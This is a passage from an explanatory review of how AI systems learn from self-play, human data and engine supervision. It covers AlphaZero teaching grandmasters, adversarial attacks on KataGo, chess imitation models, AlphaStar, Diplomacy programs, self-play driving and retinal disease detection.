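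In two of four training runs, AlphaZero also quickly adopted the Berlin defence, which masters long thought a slightly inferior reply to a common opening. In the other two it settled on the traditional reply, so the same method does not always follow the same path.

The comparison with history covers only opening moves, and only 135 of the recorded games date from before 1800. The timing also depends on settings such as how often the program refreshes the network that generates its games. The formulas show that a concept can be recovered from the network, but not that the network uses it. They work only for concepts that people have already named.

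### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people had not named. They chose positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They then looked for directions in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the preferred line at every move, and treated each one as a candidate concept.

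Candidate concepts had to pass two tests. To count as teachable, a concept had to improve an earlier version of AlphaZero's play on new positions after that version trained on examples of it. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To count as new, a concept had to be reproduced better by patterns from AlphaZero's own games than by patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. In one surviving example, most strong players would keep attacking the enemy king with a rook, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

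Four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2,700 and 2,800, then worked through puzzles based on these concepts. They first tried to find the best move unaided, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
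| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster solved only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage, so these percentages represent gains of five, three, two and one puzzles. Together the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's explanations, and the new puzzles may have been easier. A move also counted as correct only if AlphaZero would have played it, so players could score higher by learning to predict its style. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), says more cautiously that the results "suggest an improvement".

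If grandmasters can learn from such programs, the top of the human range may rise after a machine has passed it. Professional Go has at least changed in style. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analyses professional games from 1980 to 2026 and finds that players now leave more connected fights unresolved at once, which brings their play closer to that of the engines. The trend began to accelerate after 2008, before AlphaGo, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. The paper's measure reflects style rather than strength, and is also high in games between novices.

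### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

The strongest Go programs also have a weakness that no good human player shares. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's network during its own search. Its training used less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

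KataGo is far stronger than the best human players when it runs 4,096 simulations a move, but the opponent won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against it at that setting. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations a move, the opponent still won 72 per cent of 50 games. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. The opponent lost even to human amateurs.

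People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. The expert won even after giving the program nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick to beat ELF OpenGo and several other leading programs. AlphaZero's method seems to be vulnerable as well. Wang and colleagues report that another team beat a private replica of AlphaZero in 65 per cent of games at 800 simulations a move, a setting at which the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

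KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it beats the best professionals in ordinary games, but these results narrow that claim to opponents who play in ordinary ways. They also show a limit of Elo ratings, which place every player on a single line. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat Wang's opponent, and Wang's opponent beats KataGo, and no set of four ratings can represent that cycle. A program can therefore pass the best human on a rating scale while remaining worse than a novice at one part of the game, because its rating depends on how often its opponents exploit that part. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) discusses work by Zhou and Riis, who make a related distinction between a champion and an expert and argue that training of this kind may produce champions that fail to become experts.

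In December 2022, KataGo's developers began repairing the program by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from ring positions. The original attack soon stopped working. With further training, however, Wang's opponent won 47 per cent of games against the repaired program at 4,096 simulations a move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of repair. The first was KataGo's own training on such positions, in versions that had received more than twice as much of it as the repaired version that Wang and colleagues attacked. A new ring attack won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations, and another won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version at 65,536. An unrelated attack, which leads KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, won 91 per cent against the December version at 512 simulations, but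 it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Another repair alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new attacker. The final version beat all of those attackers, but a fresh one, trained with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's computing, won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations, again by capturing a ring. The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply.

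Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, to test whether the original design caused KataGo to misjudge rings of stones. The new program reached professional strength but lost to the same kind of attack. They think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore, and it may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails on rings.

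## Chess models trained only on human games

A version of AlphaGo Zero trained on human games stayed weaker than AlphaGo Zero itself, but that result doesn't show whether a network can become stronger than the people it copies. Testing this directly requires knowing how strong the best player in the training data is. Researchers can control this in chess because the online server Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings, which lets them leave out everyone above a chosen level.

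Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained networks of 50 million parameters on Lichess games from 2023. They capped player ratings at 1,000 for one network, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The networks' only task was to predict the next character in game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The researchers gave them no rules, no picture of the board, no player ratings and no reward for winning, though each record included the result.

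Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three weakened settings that the team had rated at about 1,550, 1,840 and 2,140 on Lichess. A network that produced no legal move in five attempts lost the game.

The results depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a network chooses its moves. The network gives each possible move a probability. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, and at a temperature close to 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. At 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500, while the network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not exceed that rating. One passage in *Transcendence* suggests that the first network was nearer 1,450, but even then its expected score against the best player in its training data would be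 about 93 per cent.

### Why the likeliest move can beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as a case in which the trained model earns a higher average reward than the best of the people who produced its data. In chess the reward for a move could be 1 if it is the best move and 0 otherwise. Their theory assumes unlimited data and *k* players who all face the same positions and contribute equally. The trained model then ends up with the average of the players' move probabilities:

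model's probability of a move = (1/*k*) × (sum of the *k* players' probabilities of that move)

Their first proposition is that a model that samples moves from this average never outperforms the best player, because its reward is the mean of the players' rewards and can't exceed the highest of them. If three players find the best move 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the time, a model that copies the group exactly finds it 40 per cent of the time.

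The second proposition is that sampling at a low temperature can beat the best player if and only if always choosing the likeliest move does. Choosing the likeliest move amounts to taking a vote among the players. Suppose a position has seven legal moves, and each player plays the best one 40 per cent of the time and each of the other six 10 per cent of the time. Sampling gives the best move 40 per cent of the time, the same as each player, while always choosing the likeliest move gives the best move every time.

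Sampling at a temperature *τ* between 0 and 1 raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the best move's probability of 0.4 becomes 0.16 and each other move's 0.1 becomes 0.01 before rescaling, so the model plays the best move 73 per cent of the time. At 0.25, it does so 98 per cent of the time.

By the third proposition, the data can even come from a single player, as long as the player sometimes chooses the best move and otherwise moves at random. The random moves spread across all the options, so the best move still gets the most votes.

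The fourth proposition covers specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in one type of position and at random in the rest. In an example with five specialists, each has a different fifth of the positions, and every position has ten legal moves. Each specialist finds the best move in 28 per cent of positions, which is all of those in their own type and a tenth of the others. In every position, averaging the five specialists' move probabilities gives the best move 28 per cent and every other move 8 per cent. A model that plays the most likely move under this average therefore plays perfectly in every position, although each specialist does so in only one type.

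Real chess does not fit the assumptions well. After about move 15, almost every position is new, so the network does not have several players' moves from the same position to combine and has to treat similar positions alike. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether low temperature helped in the way the theory predicts. They took 100 games played at a temperature of 0.001 by the network trained on players rated up to 1,000. For each move, they compared Stockfish's estimate of the network's winning chances with its estimates for 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1.

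Low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 per cent, and the share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Most of the gain in winning chances came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders, which a vote among them would remove.

### Mistakes that many players share

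Choosing the most common human move fails when many players make the same mistake. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a position, but 45 per cent choose the same tempting alternative. A model that always plays the most common move gets this position wrong every time, while a model that samples moves as often as humans play them gets it right 40 per cent of the time.

Averaging therefore removes scattered errors but leaves shared ones. Imitation does have a ceiling, but it is above the level of the average contributor and, when most errors are scattered, above that of the best one too. Voting also can't find a strong move that only a few players would consider, because the other players would outvote them. Zhang and colleagues say their results show the removal of errors and offer no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

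The maximum strength of a chess model trained only on human games depends on how many mistakes the players share. Some evidence comes from Maia, a set of nine networks, each trained on games by players at one rating level, from 1,100 to 1,900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each network plays above the level of its data. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1,100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

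Many blunders remain after averaging over human players, however. When a person made a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia's top prediction was that exact move more than 25 per cent of the time. Anderson and colleagues also show a position where the Maia networks predict that players rated below about 1,500 will choose a tempting but wrong pawn move. A vote among those players would get that position wrong.

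People can also gain from voting. About 143,000 people played together against Magnus Carlsen over six and a half weeks in 2025 and drew (Michigan Public, 2025). This is weak evidence for what voting alone can do, because it was only one game and the crowd had advisers (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*).

Outside chess, a vote can overcome shared mistakes if the people who know the answer speak up more often. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* by training a small language model on simulated experts' writing about fictional people and places, then asking it to complete facts. With 100 experts, each right about 20 per cent of the facts and randomly wrong about the rest, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it chose its most likely answer.

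They then made the experts write more about the subjects they knew best. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts (1 per cent in one test). In the chess example, if the 40 per cent who know the best move contributed twice as often as everyone else, they would outvote the 45 per cent by 80 to 45. But chess offers little of this correction, because players have to move in every position, including those they misunderstand.

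Abreu and colleagues also asked the model questions that no single expert could answer, because each one required combining facts that different experts knew. The model got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut based on which words occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 per cent right. They did not test whether a model can discover skills that none of its sources has.

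### Stronger players, smaller gains

The rating gain from voting shrinks as the players in the data get better. If it were always 500 points, a network trained on grandmasters' games would be superhuman.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the variety of the players' moves. In positions that occur often enough to compare, they measured how evenly players' choices were spread over the legal moves. The spread was widest among players rated up to 1,000, narrower up to 1,300 and narrowest up to 1,500. They infer that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player in the same way. The evidence is thin because it rests on three sets of games and leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat.

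The networks themselves may also limit performance. Two of them reached about the same rating although the best players in their data were 300 points apart, which would make sense if a network of this size can only reach about 1,500 without seeing the board. Maia shows a similar pattern. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the blogger jk_182 gave three of the Maia networks 20,552 chess puzzles and recorded their most likely moves. The weakest and strongest networks scored only 24 points apart, although the players they had learned from were 800 points apart.

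A larger network gets further with human games. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, a separate team (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) trained Allie, a network with 355 million parameters, on 91 million blitz games from Lichess. They balanced the games so that all levels of play were about equally common. Every game record begins with both players' ratings, so the team can set Allie to play like a person of a given level. They tested several versions in 7,483 games against 2,412 people.

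| Network playing its likeliest move | Players it learned from or imitated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 50 million parameters | Up to 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| The same design | Up to 1,300 | About 1,500 |
| The same design | Up to 1,500 | No higher than its data |
| Maia 1100 | About 1,100 | 1,411 on puzzles |
| Maia 1500 | About 1,500 | 1,434 on puzzles |
| Maia 1900 | About 1,900 | 1,435 on puzzles |
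| Allie | Set to play like a 2,500-rated player | 2,260 against 2,500-rated opponents |

Puzzle ratings and game ratings are on different scales, so Maia's scores don't measure how far each network is above or below the level of its training data. Better data made almost no difference to the scores.

Allie had trouble copying strong players. When it sampled its moves and imitated its opponent's level, it played at a rating of 1,134 against opponents rated 1,100, but only 2,136 against opponents rated 2,500. Choosing the most likely move instead raised the latter to 2,260, still well short of 2,500.

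The network probably lacked the ability to calculate ahead. Game records contain the moves strong players chose but not the lines they examined and rejected, and the network has to produce its move in one step. When the team let Allie look ahead along about 50 lines per move, its rating against 2,500-rated opponents rose to 2,318. When they let it search more in positions where it predicted that a person would think for longer, it reached 2,528. Everything it knew about chess still came from human games. Search might add more, because the team set Allie to match its opponents' level rather than to play as well as possible. Its rating was still below those of the best players on Lichess, which approach 3,000.

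Training a chess model on grandmasters' games alone does not stop it from making illegal moves. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes a model that combines several networks, each tuned on one grandmaster's games, and chooses which to rely on in each position. It outscored a single network made by averaging their parameters by up to 3 percentage points. It also beat versions whose networks had learned from random mixtures of games, so the differences between players were useful. But the opponent in these tests was Stockfish at its lowest level, and blocking illegal moves raised the networks' scores by 11 to 15 percentage points. In the earlier *The Chess Transformer* (2020), Noever, Ciolino and Kalin tuned the language model GPT-2 on over two million games, most of them by players rated above 2,000, and about 10 per cent of its moves were illegal.

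Copying a strong player can also fall short for a reason unrelated to voting. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested imitation in a table game where players steer pegs to knock a ball into a goal. As the number of expert examples grew 60-fold, a network got steadily better at predicting the expert's actions, but its results stayed below the expert's by the same small margin. This is probably because a small error puts the network in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to follow and its errors build up.

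### Learning from an engine's judgements

A network can also imitate a teacher that is stronger than any person. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million games people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds per move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict these estimates rather than the players' moves. The network chooses a move by estimating the winning chance of every legal move and playing the move with the highest chance, without looking further ahead.

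In blitz games against people on Lichess, this network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895. Allie's somewhat larger network reached 2,260 there without search. The comparison is rough because the two networks received different inputs and played different opponents, but a gap of more than 600 points suggests that the teacher matters a great deal.

Even so, the network was weaker than its teacher. In a tournament between programs, its rating was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move. That gap implies an expected score of about 9 per cent against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to take a network much beyond the engine that supplied the answers. Voting probably adds little here, because the estimates come from one consistent program and contain few random errors to average out.

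The network was also rated about 600 points lower on Lichess against other programs than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

The training target also mattered. A smaller network trained to predict Stockfish's estimate for every legal move solved 83 per cent of puzzles, while one trained to copy only Stockfish's chosen move solved 66 per cent. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of data, since estimating every move yields about 29 times as much from the same positions.

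Training a model on a strong engine's moves does not guarantee strong play, either. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) discusses ChessLLM, a language model that its developers tuned on Stockfish's best moves. Even with ten attempts at each move, the model was rated only 1,530 in matches against Stockfish's lowest levels.

The strongest recent results come from a better network design and different training data. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself, searching before every move. The network was rated 2,374 when it played its most likely move and 2,466 when it estimated the value of every legal move. The 270-million-parameter network is rated 2,299 on the same scale and needs far more computing per move.

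In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues also found that networks taught by two different kinds of Leela network ended up about equally strong, and concluded that a teacher's strength matters far more than its design. When they trained networks of the same basic design on human games instead, they got the best available predictor of human moves, which is right 57.1 per cent of the time. With search added, the Leela-taught network made the full engine more than 100 points stronger than its previous network had, and Leela later beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

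## StarCraft, Diplomacy and driving, where self-play needed human examples

In Go and chess, programs that learned only from their own games became stronger than the best human players. Self-play has worked less well elsewhere, for two reasons. In a long game with many choices, random play may almost never produce a strategy that works, so the program has nothing to improve. And when success depends on cooperating with people, a program that has played only with copies of itself may learn habits that no person shares. Human examples help with both problems, but more computing power or better methods might remove the need for them only in the first.

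### Finding a strategy in StarCraft

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings in real time. Each sees only part of the map. A program chooses from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. In the 2017 paper *StarCraft II*, which introduced the game as a research problem, standard reinforcement learning programs could not beat the easiest built-in opponent.

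Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give an example of the difficulty in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training steers it away from them. To discover that aircraft can be useful, it would have to build them and use them well in the same game, which is very unlikely to happen through random variation.

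As a rough illustration, if a strategy needs 30 particular choices and random play makes each one 10 per cent of the time, the whole strategy appears about once in 10³⁰ games. If the reward comes only at the end, a player gets no credit for making 29 of the choices correctly. Exploration is easier in Go, because even random players finish the game with a winner, and slightly better moves immediately raise the chance of winning.

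DeepMind's AlphaStar therefore started with human games. Its network learned to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22 per cent of players, then trained further on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. After this stage its average rating was 3,699, higher than 84 per cent of ranked players. But the players it copied had ratings from about 3,500 to more than 6,200, so it was still near the bottom of that group.

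AlphaStar then trained for 44 days against a large collection of programs, including earlier versions of itself and others whose only purpose was to expose its weaknesses. Human games still guided its training in two ways. The training penalized it whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network, and sometimes gave it extra reward for building the same things in the same order as a person had in a recorded game.

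The final version had ratings between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of players. It was still within the human range, since Dario Wünsch, a professional player on the team, had a rating of about 6,336. He remarks in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) that its control of units did not feel superhuman. AlphaStar reached the human range by imitation and improved within it by reinforcement learning. The results don't show whether longer training would have taken it past the best players.

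To measure how much the human games mattered, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions that used them to different degrees.

| Version of AlphaStar | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

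On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0 and the easiest built-in opponent is rated 418, so the version without human data was much weaker than an opponent designed for beginners.

Reinforcement learning that started from the imitation network scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone, while adding the penalty raised the score by another 380. Human games therefore helped more as a guide during training than as a starting point. DeepMind explains that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones and abandons the rest before it has learned to use them well.

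DeepMind also says that a program without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies. The experiment shows only that learning from scratch failed with that method, on one map and with one race, in runs of 10 billion steps.

### Other ways to solve the exploration problem

Developers can supply human knowledge through the rewards instead. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, learned without human demonstrations and beat a professional team. But its developers designed rewards by hand for progress within a game, so the program got feedback before the game ended. They also simplified some of the rules and restricted which characters players could use.

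Self-play can also work without demonstrations or hand-made rewards. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that learned an online strategy game by playing only against its current self, with a reward only at the end of each game. How hard a game is to explore therefore depends on the game and the training method, and length or complexity alone does not make human examples necessary.

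Diplomacy offers a clearer test, because researchers have trained programs from scratch on both a two-player and a seven-player version. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and whoever controls 18 of its 34 supply centres wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support a move by its own side or by another player, so alliances matter. Researchers often use "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

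A Diplomacy player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows a position in which only two sets save Austria from a strong French attack, and a random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. The paper's program, DORA, takes the orders it currently rates highest, changes those of a few neighbouring units, and adds the best new set to its options if that set does better against the opponent's expected play. In the paper's tests, this search raised DORA's Elo rating from 927 to 1,023, while trying completely random orders raised it only to 956.

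DORA learned the two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with no human data and no hand-designed rewards. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, the harder side. Its average score, corrected for luck, was 78 per cent. Like KataGo, it was superhuman but exploitable, and a program trained only to beat it won about 90 per cent of their games. DORA shows that better exploration can replace human examples even when a player has an enormous number of options.

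The robotics company Skild AI still sees a use for human examples at the start of training. But it argues in *Physical Self-Play* (2026) that its robot model S1 is "capped at human capability" because it first trained on human data, and that self-play will take robots far beyond that. In simulation, a model played football against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only goal. The company reports that after 140 simulated years the model could dribble, shield the ball and tackle, and that it then put the model into a humanoid robot. Skild AI gives no results against people, and it says that robots in existing football competitions are still far below human level. The demonstration is therefore evidence that self-play can teach a robot new skills, but not that it can make one better than people.

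### Why self-play can settle on the wrong conventions

The theory behind self-play is strongest for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. Whatever the opponent does, a player who follows it wins, draws and loses equally often:

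expected score = ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0

In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can gain a long-run advantage over a player who uses an equilibrium strategy. Suitable self-play methods approach such a strategy if they have enough computing power. A program can therefore learn to avoid losing to people on average without knowing anything about how they play.

Cooperation removes this guarantee. Suppose two allies each choose whether to attack in the north or the south, and each earns 1 point if they choose the same place and 0 if they don't. Always meeting in the north and always meeting in the south are both equilibria, and self-play may settle on either because both earn the full reward. A program that has learned to go north will score nothing with an ally who always goes south.

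With ten independent choices of this kind, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally good sets of conventions, and people may use only one of them. Extra training cannot show the program which one people use, because all of them earn the same reward. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that even unlimited computing would not guarantee good play with people. Their clearest example is that programs inventing a language from scratch would almost certainly not invent English.

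Human data therefore serve different purposes in StarCraft and Diplomacy. In StarCraft, they only help a program get started and guide its exploration, because it can win without playing as people do. Diplomacy depends on alliances with people, so human behaviour is part of the task and a program needs some source of information about it. This need depends more on cooperation than on the number of players. Self-play without human data produced a superhuman program for six-player poker, where players have few chances to cooperate.

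DORA's results in the seven-player game fit this account. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres divided by the sum of all players' squared numbers. Three surviving players with 14, 12 and 8 centres would score about 49, 36 and 16 per cent. Seven equally good players would each average one-seventh, or 14.3 per cent.

| One player | Six copies of | The one player's score |
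|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | A second DORA, from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| The second DORA | The first DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored below average among SearchBots, while a SearchBot among DORAs scored almost nothing, so DORA was strong within its own way of playing. In the last two rows, two DORAs that differed only in the random numbers used in training each did badly among copies of the other, so the mismatch was not simply between people and machines. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as evidence that their training had settled on different equilibria.

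### Diplomacy programs that stay close to human play

Starting from human games helped. The same team trained another program whose networks had first learned from people, and during self-play it kept using a human-trained network to suggest which orders to consider. It scored 36.3 per cent against six SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent against six DORAs, so the human data had moved it towards human conventions without making it play well under every convention.

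A human starting point is not always enough, because self-play can move a program away from it. In their 2022 work, Bakhtin and colleagues kept their program, Diplodocus, close to human play throughout training by changing what it tried to maximise:

adjusted value = expected score − *λ* × distance from human play

The distance measures how much the program's probabilities for different orders differ from those of a network trained to imitate people. The number *λ* sets how heavily the method penalizes that difference. In the simplest version, the probability of a set of orders is proportional to the probability the imitation network gives it, multiplied by e^(*Q*/*λ*), where *Q* is the orders' expected score.

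Suppose people choose one option 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and the rarer option is worth 0.1 more. The program picks the rarer option about 23 per cent of the time with *λ* at 0.1, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with *λ* at 0.01. A small *λ* lets a program depart from human habits when another option is clearly better, while still following them when two options are about equally good. Diplodocus modelled other players with a range of *λ* values and used a low one for its own moves, so they followed human habits less closely than the moves it predicted for others.

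In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. They scored 27 and 26 per cent, while DORA came 32nd with 13 per cent. The people ranged from beginners to experts, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best of them. Three expert players examined the games without knowing which player was which, and all picked a Diplodocus version as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

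Cicero extended this approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues trained it on 125,261 online games, 40,408 of which included conversations (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). A planning program chose moves, with a penalty for departing from human behaviour, and a language model wrote messages to match the plan. In 40 games against people who did not know it was a program, Cicero's average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game.

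Training on general human writing may reduce the need for game records. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model that outperformed an earlier specialised network after further training on only 100 Diplomacy games. But its opponents were other programs, so the result provides little evidence about whether it could cooperate with people.

### Adding a little human driving to self-play

Drivers have their own destinations but rely on each other to follow the same customs. A program rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive on the wrong side of the road. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human driving data it takes to correct such habits.

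The simulated traffic scenes lasted nine seconds and came from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. A driver earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A small network first learned to imitate between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving. A new network then trained by self-play, with a penalty for differing from the imitator, for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. This took 15 hours on one consumer graphics chip.

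For the main test, the program controlled one car in 10,000 new scenes while all the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Training | Human driving used | Collisions where the program was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |
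| Self-play with penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation only (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation only (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut these collisions by two-thirds, and adding more made little difference. The collisions were also milder. The impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 23 per cent of the pure self-play program's at-fault collisions, compared with 2 per cent for a program with the penalty. The pure self-play program also drove more hurriedly, finishing scenes in 3.8 seconds on average instead of 6.4.

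With 30 minutes of human data, the program left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenes, compared with 0.6 per cent for pure self-play. Both versions completed about 97 per cent of scenes without an accident, while the imitation network trained on those 30 minutes completed only 37 per cent. Self-play therefore supplied nearly all the driving skill, and the human examples mostly changed how the program behaved around others.

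Cornelisse and colleagues found that the number of scenes used for self-play mattered more. Each scene supplies a road layout, starting positions and destinations. On ordinary test scenes, the program given 30 minutes of human driving data was at fault in a collision 14 per cent of the time after training on 10 scenes and 0.7 per cent after 50,000. The team also tested the programs on the 200 scenes where the recorded paths of road users crossed most often.

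| Maps used in self-play | At-fault collisions, no human driving | At-fault collisions, 30 minutes of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Examples of human driving helped at every size but could not make up for a lack of variety. The maps also come from recorded traffic, so even the program trained without them learned in situations that people had created.

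Hand-designed rewards can also replace human examples in driving, as they did in Dota 2. Cornelisse and colleagues note that GIGAFLOW, an earlier program, learned cautious driving through self-play without demonstrations, but its developers had to tune nine reward terms.

The test is only a rough measure of how well a program drives among people, because recorded drivers cannot react to it. Programs that trained directly against the recordings had an even lower at-fault collision rate in this test, 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, but collided more when they drove among copies of themselves. The study gives no collision rate for human drivers in the same scenes, so it can't show whether any of the programs had reached the human range.

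## Eye scans, proteins and hurricanes, where systems learn from measurements

Driving programs need some human examples because they share the road with people. Other questions have right answers that don't depend on anyone's habits, such as whether a patient is ill, what shape a protein folds into or where a storm will go. A system can learn to answer these questions from experts' judgements or from recorded facts. Google researchers came close to a controlled comparison of the two by training networks both ways on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye.

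### One kind of photograph, two kinds of label

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a disease called diabetic retinopathy, and doctors look for the damage in photographs. In 2016 Gulshan, Peng and colleagues trained a network on 128,175 such photographs, each graded by three to seven doctors from a panel of 54 American eye doctors. They tested it on two other sets, of 9,963 and 1,748 photographs, and treated the majority verdict of seven or eight specialists as the correct answer.

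They scored it by AUC, the chance that a system rates a randomly chosen diseased eye as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.991 and 0.990 on the two sets. On a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, it got 0.95, against 0.91 for the median doctor on the panel. This put it in the upper part of the human range, and AI Impacts used the result as the end point of its estimate of how long AI took to cross that range for this disease. When the team trained the network on smaller portions of the data, the gains levelled off at around 60,000 photographs.

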